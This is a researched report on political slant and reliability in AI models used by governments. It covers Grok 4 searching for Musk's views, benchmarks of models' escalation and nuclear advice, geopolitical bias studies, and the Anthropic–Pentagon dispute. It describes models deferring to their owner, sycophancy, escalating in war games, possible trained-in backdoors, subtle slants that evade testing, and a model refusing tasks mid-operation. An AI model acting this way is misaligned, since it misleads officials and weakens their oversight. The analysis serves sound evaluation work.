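Willison checked Grok's system prompt for a hidden instruction, the obvious explanation, but found no mention of Musk there or in the instructions for the search tool. Grok readily repeated its prompt when he asked. The prompt included instructions to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy and to treat media viewpoints as biased, and it still contained a line about politically incorrect claims.

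Willison's best guess was that Grok 4 had inferred from facts about itself that it should look up Musk's opinion. Its prompt stated that xAI had built it, and its training data would have shown that Musk owns xAI. A question beginning "who do you support" is about Grok's own opinion, and the model's reasoning started from the premise that it had none. It could search X, so looking up its owner's opinion was one way to answer. This would explain why "who should one support", which isn't about Grok's own opinion, led to a broader search.

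On 15 July xAI gave nearly the same explanation. It said that when asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that it had none and, because it was made by xAI, searched for what xAI or Musk might have said "to align itself with the company". xAI had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, but an outsider had reached it four days earlier, using evidence that any subscriber could check.

Neither account rules out a contribution from training. If xAI had rewarded answers that agreed with Musk, the model might have learned to look for his opinions, and outsiders could not have seen this in the prompt. The Decoder reported that Grok's answers about Musk and Trump stayed softer even after xAI withdrew the February instruction, and took this as a sign that the company might also be retraining the model or using other controls. An xAI engineer replied "Good point" to a call for more openness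 about such controls.

An edit by an employee and an inference by a model create different problems for a customer. The May edit was a specific change that an employee made to a file at a specific time, so xAI could find it and reverse it. It was also crude enough to show up in answers about baseball. If xAI is right, nobody told Grok 4 to look up its owner's opinions; the model inferred that it should. The behaviour appeared only when someone asked for the model's view on a contested subject. Stricter control over who may edit the prompt would have prevented the May edit but not the Grok 4 behaviour. Any model that has learned who made it could in principle draw a similar inference, even if its developer doesn't want to influence anybody.

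The published prompts would not have fully warned a buyer about any of the three episodes. xAI began publishing them only after the May incident. Its July apology blamed a prompt that included the words "You tell it like it is", but Willison found that this text was missing from the published history, which xAI was updating by hand. Grok 4's prompt had no line telling it to consult Musk's views. Asking the model was not a reliable check either. In May Grok told a user that its creators had instructed it to discuss "white genocide", which roughly matched what xAI later admitted. In July it denied having instructions to consult Musk. That was apparently true, but it would have falsely reassured an official, because Grok looked up his views anyway.

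xAI's remedy was another instruction. As Willison recorded, the company added a line saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A second addition told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. It was meant to stop Grok from finding the "MechaHitler" joke when someone asked for its surname, and *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reproduces a Grok 4 prompt that includes it. A fix of this kind belongs to the prompt and not to the weights. An agency that runs the model with its own instructions has to copy the line, or test whether the model still needs it.

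### The Pentagon's purchase

The Pentagon announced its award to xAI on 14 July 2025, six days after the Hitler posts and one day before xAI announced its fix for the Musk searches. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that xAI launched its government business on the same day as the award. The award went ahead before the public had seen any independent check of the fix. Negotiations must have started before the posts and the searches, however, so the dates don't show that officials knew about the searches and ignored them.

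Objections came quickly, mostly from Democrats. A group of Jewish House members asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the department had verified for itself that Musk could not alter the government's version of Grok on his own. Minority Leader Chuck Schumer condemned the contract on the Senate floor, according to FedScoop. In September, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether officials had discussed the deal with Musk while he was working for the government. Her office's statement, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), cites a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had spent months considering other companies. Warren also warned that Grok "could harm DoD's strategic decision-making", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI*.

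The Pentagon said little about testing. For its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked what the department had done to check that the four companies' models could be trusted. An official replied that the department "will assess" opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was using "risk management practices", and declined to add anything. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, called the answer a missed opportunity because it did not mention test and evaluation, the military's standard process for checking equipment. Heidy Khlaaf cited Grok as an example of why such testing matters. She said companies can always nudge a model toward a view, which gives them "far too much control over our military systems". When DefenseScoop asked about Warren's letter, a spokesperson said the department replies to members of Congress directly,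 so any answers she received may never become public.

The department nevertheless signed an agreement in December 2025 to put Grok on GenAI.mil, and in January Hegseth said that Grok would go live there within the month. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026), six senators then asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed the earlier incidents before this announcement and whether it had compared Grok with other models. Grok arrived on 31 August 2026, seven months late, under the brand name Starshield AI. In its release, the Department of War said Grok would serve tasks from market research to supply chains, and called it "engineered for secure, consistent enterprise use". The release does not describe any tests of Grok's political answers.

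### What is known about the government's version

Officials inside the government also had doubts about Grok. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024 found security concerns with Grok that other models did not have. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok, partly because its training data was hard to trace and xAI had done too little adversarial testing. A team at the GSA later found "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. His team had circulated memos on Grok's safety problems. Most of this comes from unnamed sources. On the record,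 the GSA said that it evaluates every model rigorously, and the Pentagon's spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board.

People who had reviewed Grok in the government setting also told the Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. According to Futurism, the GSA considered Grok too sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with the user. This differs from deferring to Musk, because a sycophantic model repeats the official's own opinion. The Journal's report does not mention any test of whether the government's Grok looks up its owner's views. In a March 2026 letter, Warren asked whether the Pentagon had tested and evaluated Grok at all (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

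There are reasons to expect the military's version of Grok to resemble the public one in some ways. Common Dreams reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn statement that the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, called the Grok Gov Model. A derivative can inherit tendencies from the original's training, though its system prompt may be quite different. The Department of War also promised Pentagon staff "real‑time global insights from the X platform" in its December announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. A model with that connection could search for Musk's opinions as the public version did. Without the connection, it could still draw on whatever its training data contained about those opinions, and the official using it would see no search.

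Stanley's statement also shows how close Grok has come to important decisions. He wrote that Maven, the military's AI-assisted targeting system, had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, and he praised the efficiency the Grok model had made possible. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* notes that the filing did not describe Grok as making battlefield decisions by itself. Maven had originally run on Claude, and news outlets quoted no passage describing what Grok contributed to any particular strike. Nobody has identified a strike, or any other state decision, that changed because Grok gave weight to Musk's opinions.

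People caught the Grok 4 behaviour within two days of the model's release because xAI let users see the searches. Other kinds of favouritism leave no such trace. *Corporate Loyalty* (September 2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies. A reader can notice this only by comparing a model's answers about its maker with its answers about other companies, or by putting the same question to a rival's model. Pentagon staff can now question rival models because GenAI.mil offers three. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* points out that this lets them get "a first, second and third opinion".

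## Do models from different developers give different policy advice?

A second opinion from another developer's model is useful only if the two models would answer differently. Researchers have tested this mainly with foreign policy questions, by giving several developers' models the same scenarios and counting the answers. The models differ, most clearly on when to use force. But a developer's nationality does not reliably predict what its model will recommend, and rewording a question can change the answer as much as switching developers.

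### Advice in a crisis

Early studies put models in charge of imaginary countries. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran war games with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all five escalated, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Because such games are awkward to repeat for every new model, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of multiple-choice questions in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*.

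Their benchmark has 400 scenarios, 100 each on military escalation, intervention abroad, cooperation between states, and alliances. In one, a country has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour insists the matter is settled. The model must recommend either accepting this or sending troops into the disputed area. The researchers put different real countries into the roles, which turned the scenarios into 66,473 questions. They calculated how often each model chose each option within a scenario and then averaged across scenarios, so that scenarios with many country pairs did not dominate the result.

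Researchers tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, France's Mistral and China's Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen2 and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the only choices were force or no force, Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Llama recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended force that often to China, India or Russia. When the researchers added a third option, threatening force, Gemini mostly chose it and no longer stood out. Differences between models on intervention, cooperation and alliances were not statistically significant.

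Two versions of the same Meta model also differed widely. The Llama version with 8 billion parameters chose force at a rate 26% higher than the one with 70 billion.

The researchers' think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), later ran the benchmark on DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CSIS's *Hawkish AI?* reports that DeepSeek-V3 was significantly more hawkish than GPT-4o and Claude, and emphasizes its similarity to Qwen2, the other Chinese model. But in the same results, DeepSeek-V3 was just as close to two American models, Gemini and the small Llama.

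In August 2026 the group published a successor on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, in each of which a real country has to make a decision. Filling in the countries and some extra sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

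In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, from China's Z.ai. Almost all of these answers recommended only the threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

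Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, 27 differed significantly on escalation, 10 on arms control, and 5 on stopping another country's nuclear programme. No pair differed on whether a country should build its own nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. A model's caution on one subject did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it advised against arms-control cooperation more often than five of the other seven. An agency that picks a model for its restraint in one field would have to test it again in another. It would also have to repeat the tests for each new version, and several of these developers have already released successors.

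### When the question changes

The same model often gives a different answer when asked the same question again, so an official who asks only once may get an alarming recommendation that the model would not repeat. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek looked like one of the most aggressive models, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones.

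Changing the country being advised affected the answers more than this group's other changes to the question. On average, the eight models gave nuclear answers 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The researchers don't call this bias, because some countries do rely on early nuclear threats, and the models often cited a country's own doctrine in a sample the researchers read closely. The pattern is almost the reverse of the one in the 2025 benchmark, where models recommended force most readily to the United States and Britain. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of force, so both results can be right, but neither supports a general claim about which countries AI models push towards war.

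The group also added sentences that put pressure on the decision-maker. Saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

A deadline had a much larger effect in a crisis simulation that Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale up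 to 1,000 but gave the models only descriptions in words.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model played only 14 games, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5.2 is three games, which is weak evidence that the models differ in character. There is stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of six games without a deadline and in all eight games with one. The median of its highest score per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic attack). Payne warns that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the increase.

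Eight of the 30 actions involved some concession, and none of the three models chose any of them in 329 turns, even when losing. The models were acting as leaders and might behave differently as advisers. But if their advice had the same gap, an official who consulted all three would still not hear the case for making concessions.

### Whether a model takes its developer's side

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for political leanings in 19 models without asking them about politics directly. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers had labelled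 the figures with 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and they averaged each model's scores for each tag.

American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages. Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with progressive causes, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

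The paper's title suggests a cause, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify one, because most developers disclose too little about how they train their models. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) came closer to identifying one. It compared open-weight models from seven developers before and after the second stage of training, in which the developer rewards some answers over others. The models had to choose between two countries, across 28 pairs and three languages. Geopolitical bias appeared in the second stage, and six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or region. France's Mistral favoured France only when the question was in French.

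Two other studies did not find that models favor their developer's country. *PowerBench* (2026) tested how 24 models handle requests that would shift power from one country to another. The models treated some countries differently, but American and Chinese models were biased in the same direction. The bias was also small, with raw refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between the two sides. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' positions on United Nations resolutions with those of the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, both American, were farther from the United States than from any of the other four. One explanation in the paper is that the models reproduce the humanitarian and multilateral language common in their training data.

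These findings can be reconciled because Bladon and Bent measured how far training moved a model, whereas the other two studies measured where finished models stood. Training can move a model towards its home country's positions and still leave it far from them. The studies also used different models and tasks, which may partly explain the disagreement.

The strongest evidence that a model's answers match its home state's positions comes from an American agency. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The test used 190 open-ended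 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the newest of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, matched misleading party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

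CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from downloaded weights, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers can't have caused the slant. The slant may be difficult to remove. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, says that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance of public opinion.

Language made an even bigger difference in CAISI's next test. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from China's Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's. Its more recent evaluations have focused on other topics. CAISI's (2026) results for DeepSeek V4 Pro cover capability and cost, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards, but neither includes a score for state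 narratives.

CAISI has a stake in the result because it is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary announced the DeepSeek findings as proof that "American AI dominates". Its test also measures only how often models repeat Chinese government narratives, so it can show that DeepSeek does this more often than American models do, but not whether American models repeat US government narratives.

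### What a difference between models shows

In several of these tests, a change to the question moved the answers at least as far as a change of model did.

| Test | Between models | Within the same model or group of models |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues: share of nuclear answers | 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) | 10% when advising the United States, 31% when advising North Korea (average of eight models) |
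| Crisis games, Payne: share of games with tactical nuclear use or worse | 64% (GPT-5.2) to 86% (Claude) | GPT-5.2: 17% without a deadline, 100% with one |
| Party narratives, Ticong: share of answers matching them | 2–3% (American models), 5% (DeepSeek V3.1, in English) | DeepSeek V3.1: 5% in English, 12% in Chinese |

In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave three models the same statements about the war in Ukraine in different languages. In all three, the balance between Russian-leaning and Ukrainian-leaning answers changed with the language. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) kept a policy identical and changed only the foreign government or bloc that supported it. The models' ratings shifted, by different amounts in different models. An official who mentions a proposal's backers may therefore get a different assessment of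 the same proposal.

To compare developers, a tester has to hold all of this constant, repeat each question and shuffle the answer options. If a difference between two models remains, it must come from how the companies built them, such as the texts they collected, the size of the model or the answers they rewarded. In that case, an agency's choice of developer affects the advice it gets.

A difference in advice between models doesn't establish that anyone wanted it. Meta presumably had the same foreign policy aims for its small Llama as for its large one, yet the two gave different advice. GLM and ERNIE both come from Chinese companies but scored at opposite ends of the nuclear benchmark. Bladon and Bent's comparison shows which stage of training produced a bias, but not the motive. Raters in one country may reward answers that seem sensible to them without any instruction from the company.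 For DeepSeek there is a plausible motive, but the evidence for it comes from the Chinese government's published policy of guiding public opinion, not from the test scores alone. To prove intent, an investigator would need instructions to staff, the training data or testimony.

There is no neutral model to measure the others against. Jensen and colleagues stress that foreign policy questions seldom have a correct answer, and neither of their benchmarks includes answers from human experts. Buyl and colleagues argue that neutrality is itself a cultural and ideological idea, which is a problem for the federal rules that now require it.

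All of these tests also measured only the models' answers. No official read the recommendations, so nobody knows how many decisions would have changed. The models ran without an agency's system prompt, documents or search tools, any of which could change the results. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system that an agency uses, and such tests would provide better evidence about government advice than another comparison of public models.

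### Small nudges at scale

The measured differences are fairly large, so an agency could find them by running a benchmark. A smaller slant would be harder to notice. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a developer could multiply its power by subtly nudging the many offices that rely on the same few models.

An invented example gives a sense of the size. Suppose officials use one model to write 10,000 memos, each offering two equally good options, A and B. Whoever reads a memo adopts the first option 60% of the time. If the model lists A first in half of the memos, the effect of the order cancels out, and A's share of the decisions is:

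0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50

Now suppose the model lists A first 55% of the time:

0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51

A wins 5,100 decisions instead of 5,000. Readers in this example only slightly favor the option listed first, so a five-point slant in the memos becomes a one-point slant in the decisions. If they adopted the first option 80% of the time, the same slant would change 300 decisions instead of 100. Nobody has measured how often ministers adopt the first option, but the rate is probably lower when many people debate a decision than when one busy official signs it off.

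The government would struggle to notice this slant from its decisions. Even without a slant, the number of decisions for A would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. An excess of 100 is two standard deviations, which an ordinary statistical test would detect only about half the time.

Testing the model's outputs is much easier, provided the tester already suspects that it lists A first too often. She asks for the memo many times and counts. Suppose she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, which corresponds to 1.96 in the formula below, and wants an 80% chance of catching the slant, which corresponds to 0.84. The number of outputs she needs is:

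n = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ (1.398 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

This assumes that the outputs are independent and that a fair model would list A first exactly half the time. For most real questions nobody knows the fair rate, because one option may deserve to come first. The tester could instead compare the model with a rival developer's, but she would need about 1,560 outputs from each, and she could not tell from the difference which one was slanted.

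The slant is much harder to find if she doesn't know which topic it affects. Suppose it affects only one topic in 1,000, say the regulation of AI companies. If she mixes all the topics together, the share of memos that list the favoured option first rises from 50% to 50.005%, and she would need about 780 million outputs to detect the difference. She could instead test each topic separately, with 780 outputs for each and 780,000 in total. But a 5% risk of a false alarm on each topic would then flag about 50 topics that have no slant, along with the one that does. To keep the risk of any false alarm across the whole search at 5%, she would need a stricter threshold and about 2,400 outputs per topic, or 2.4 million in total.

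She might also be counting the wrong thing. The model might list the options fairly but describe one of them more warmly, or leave out its main drawback. The slant might also depend on the language, as it did with Kimi, in which case a search in English would miss most of it. She can shorten the list of subjects to check by starting with those in which the developer has an obvious stake, such as AI regulation and government purchasing. That would help her find a self-interested slant, but an accidental one could be on any subject.

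## Anthropic and the Pentagon: who may limit a government's use of a model

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, because the company would not drop two limits on what the Pentagon could do with Claude. Anthropic had put these limits in writing, so no benchmark was needed to find them. The dispute was about whether a developer may set such limits, and what a government may do to one that insists on them. Two federal courts have since ruled on the government's response, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon. The Pentagon has moved nearly all its classified work to other developers' models.

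### From contract talks to a ban

Anthropic and the Pentagon began talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to an August 2026 order by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

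Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each limit in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary who led the negotiations. On weapons, he argued that Claude could not yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not consider when they wrote existing law, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

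Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

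Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. Trump announced the ban the next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during that period. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

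Michael and Amodei still kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing "we are very close here".

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws that define the term differently. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review a designation under the newer law, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

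| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct at issue | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Includes "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Northern District of California (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
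| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and both bans | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

In her March ruling, Lin called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026). Her injunction restored the situation of 27 February, when the Pentagon could already have changed suppliers in the ordinary way, so it did not require the department to keep using Claude.

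Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered financial harm to one company less serious than the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

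In August, Lin ruled against the government on nearly every claim. She found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He dated the memo 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the designation. Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and had not seriously considered milder measures. She held that the 2011 law is aimed at covert acts, so it does not cover a supplier's open position on contract terms. The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had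 exceeded his constitutional powers.

The D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The judges held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. They assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic later saw the evidence, answered it and still failed to change Hegseth's mind. They said Hegseth could make a clean break without examining every way each contractor might use Claude.

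Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as requiring deception and an intent to subvert, because the word appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

### How the rulings fit together

Both rulings can stand because they apply different definitions to different orders. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. As a result, the Pentagon and its contractors must keep Claude out of the department's information systems. Anthropic's other business is safer, because Lin's ruling covers the civilian agencies that carried out Trump's ban and removes Hegseth's threat to contractors over unrelated work. But no agency has to buy Claude, and some have already replaced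 it. After one of Lin's rulings, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He was right because of the second designation.

The courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for the company's advocacy. The courts may differ partly because Lin's case also included the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth. But both reviewed a formal designation that rested on Michael's memo, and they drew opposite conclusions from it.

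On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against the March injunction was on hold while the D.C. Circuit deliberated. Axios reported in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* that an appeal against the August ruling was also likely.

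### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. On 17 March he declared to the court that this was "reasonably likely". If he was right, the Pentagon would have had a strong reason to remove Claude immediately.

The government stopped making this claim within a week. At a hearing on 24 March, its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, did not dispute that Anthropic cannot alter Claude once it is running on government systems, as S&P Global reported. He conceded that the government had no evidence that Anthropic could update the model without the Pentagon's consent, though he said an audit was under way. In his next declaration, dated the same day, Michael left out interference during an operation and discussed only the risk from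 updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

Anthropic cannot reach or patch the weights of a model installed on the Pentagon's own systems. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a new version, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon then test with prompts that resemble real work, comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. The old copy keeps running until the Pentagon decides to replace it. An agency that uses the ordinary commercial service is more exposed to Anthropic's influence, because Anthropic's safeguards there can intervene while someone is using the model.

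Hamilton told Lin that Anthropic might go beyond raising objections and "manipulate the software" in future versions so that it did not work as the Pentagon expected. At a second hearing, on 30 July, government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate one as it would a piece of hardware, according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*. Lin was not persuaded. She wrote that the Pentagon tests every version before using it and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a harmful change.

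Lin's finding was about which side had produced evidence in a lawsuit, so it doesn't show that the tests would work. A slant confined to one narrow subject can take millions of outputs to find. A developer could also, in principle, train in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The backdoor would be in the weights on delivery and would need no later signal from the company. So the government has a good technical argument about future versions but, as it conceded in court, Claude is no riskier in this respect than other developers' models. Lin concluded that the government's only objection specific to Anthropic was a lack of "trust".

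The D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on updates. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber". The Pentagon does depend on updates, since an army that refuses them all will soon have an outdated model. Katsas also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two contract clauses could not cause such a failure, because they have no effect on the model's weights. The model would have to refuse the task because of its training. Any developer's model could do that, and the Pentagon could test for it in advance by giving the model the same task.

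### The case against a private veto

The government's best argument is that a software supplier should not be able to forbid a military operation that the law permits and the responsible officials have approved, just because the supplier thinks the law is too weak. This argument doesn't depend on sabotage. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law and courts can stop an unlawful order, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Modern forces also depend on many suppliers, and if the makers of chips, satellites and cloud services each added their own conditions, commanders would have to follow rules that no legislature had written.

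The problem is worse when a decision is urgent. Michael told Lin's court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Under such an arrangement, a commander whose base was under drone attack would have to reach an executive in San Francisco before letting software fire without waiting for a person. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account is accurate, the policy itself would have given the company a say in urgent cases.

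The Pentagon's other example is weaker. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use. Lin noted that Michael had not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it. Even so, a commander who hears that the only supplier is asking questions about the last operation may reasonably wonder whether the software will keep working during the next one.

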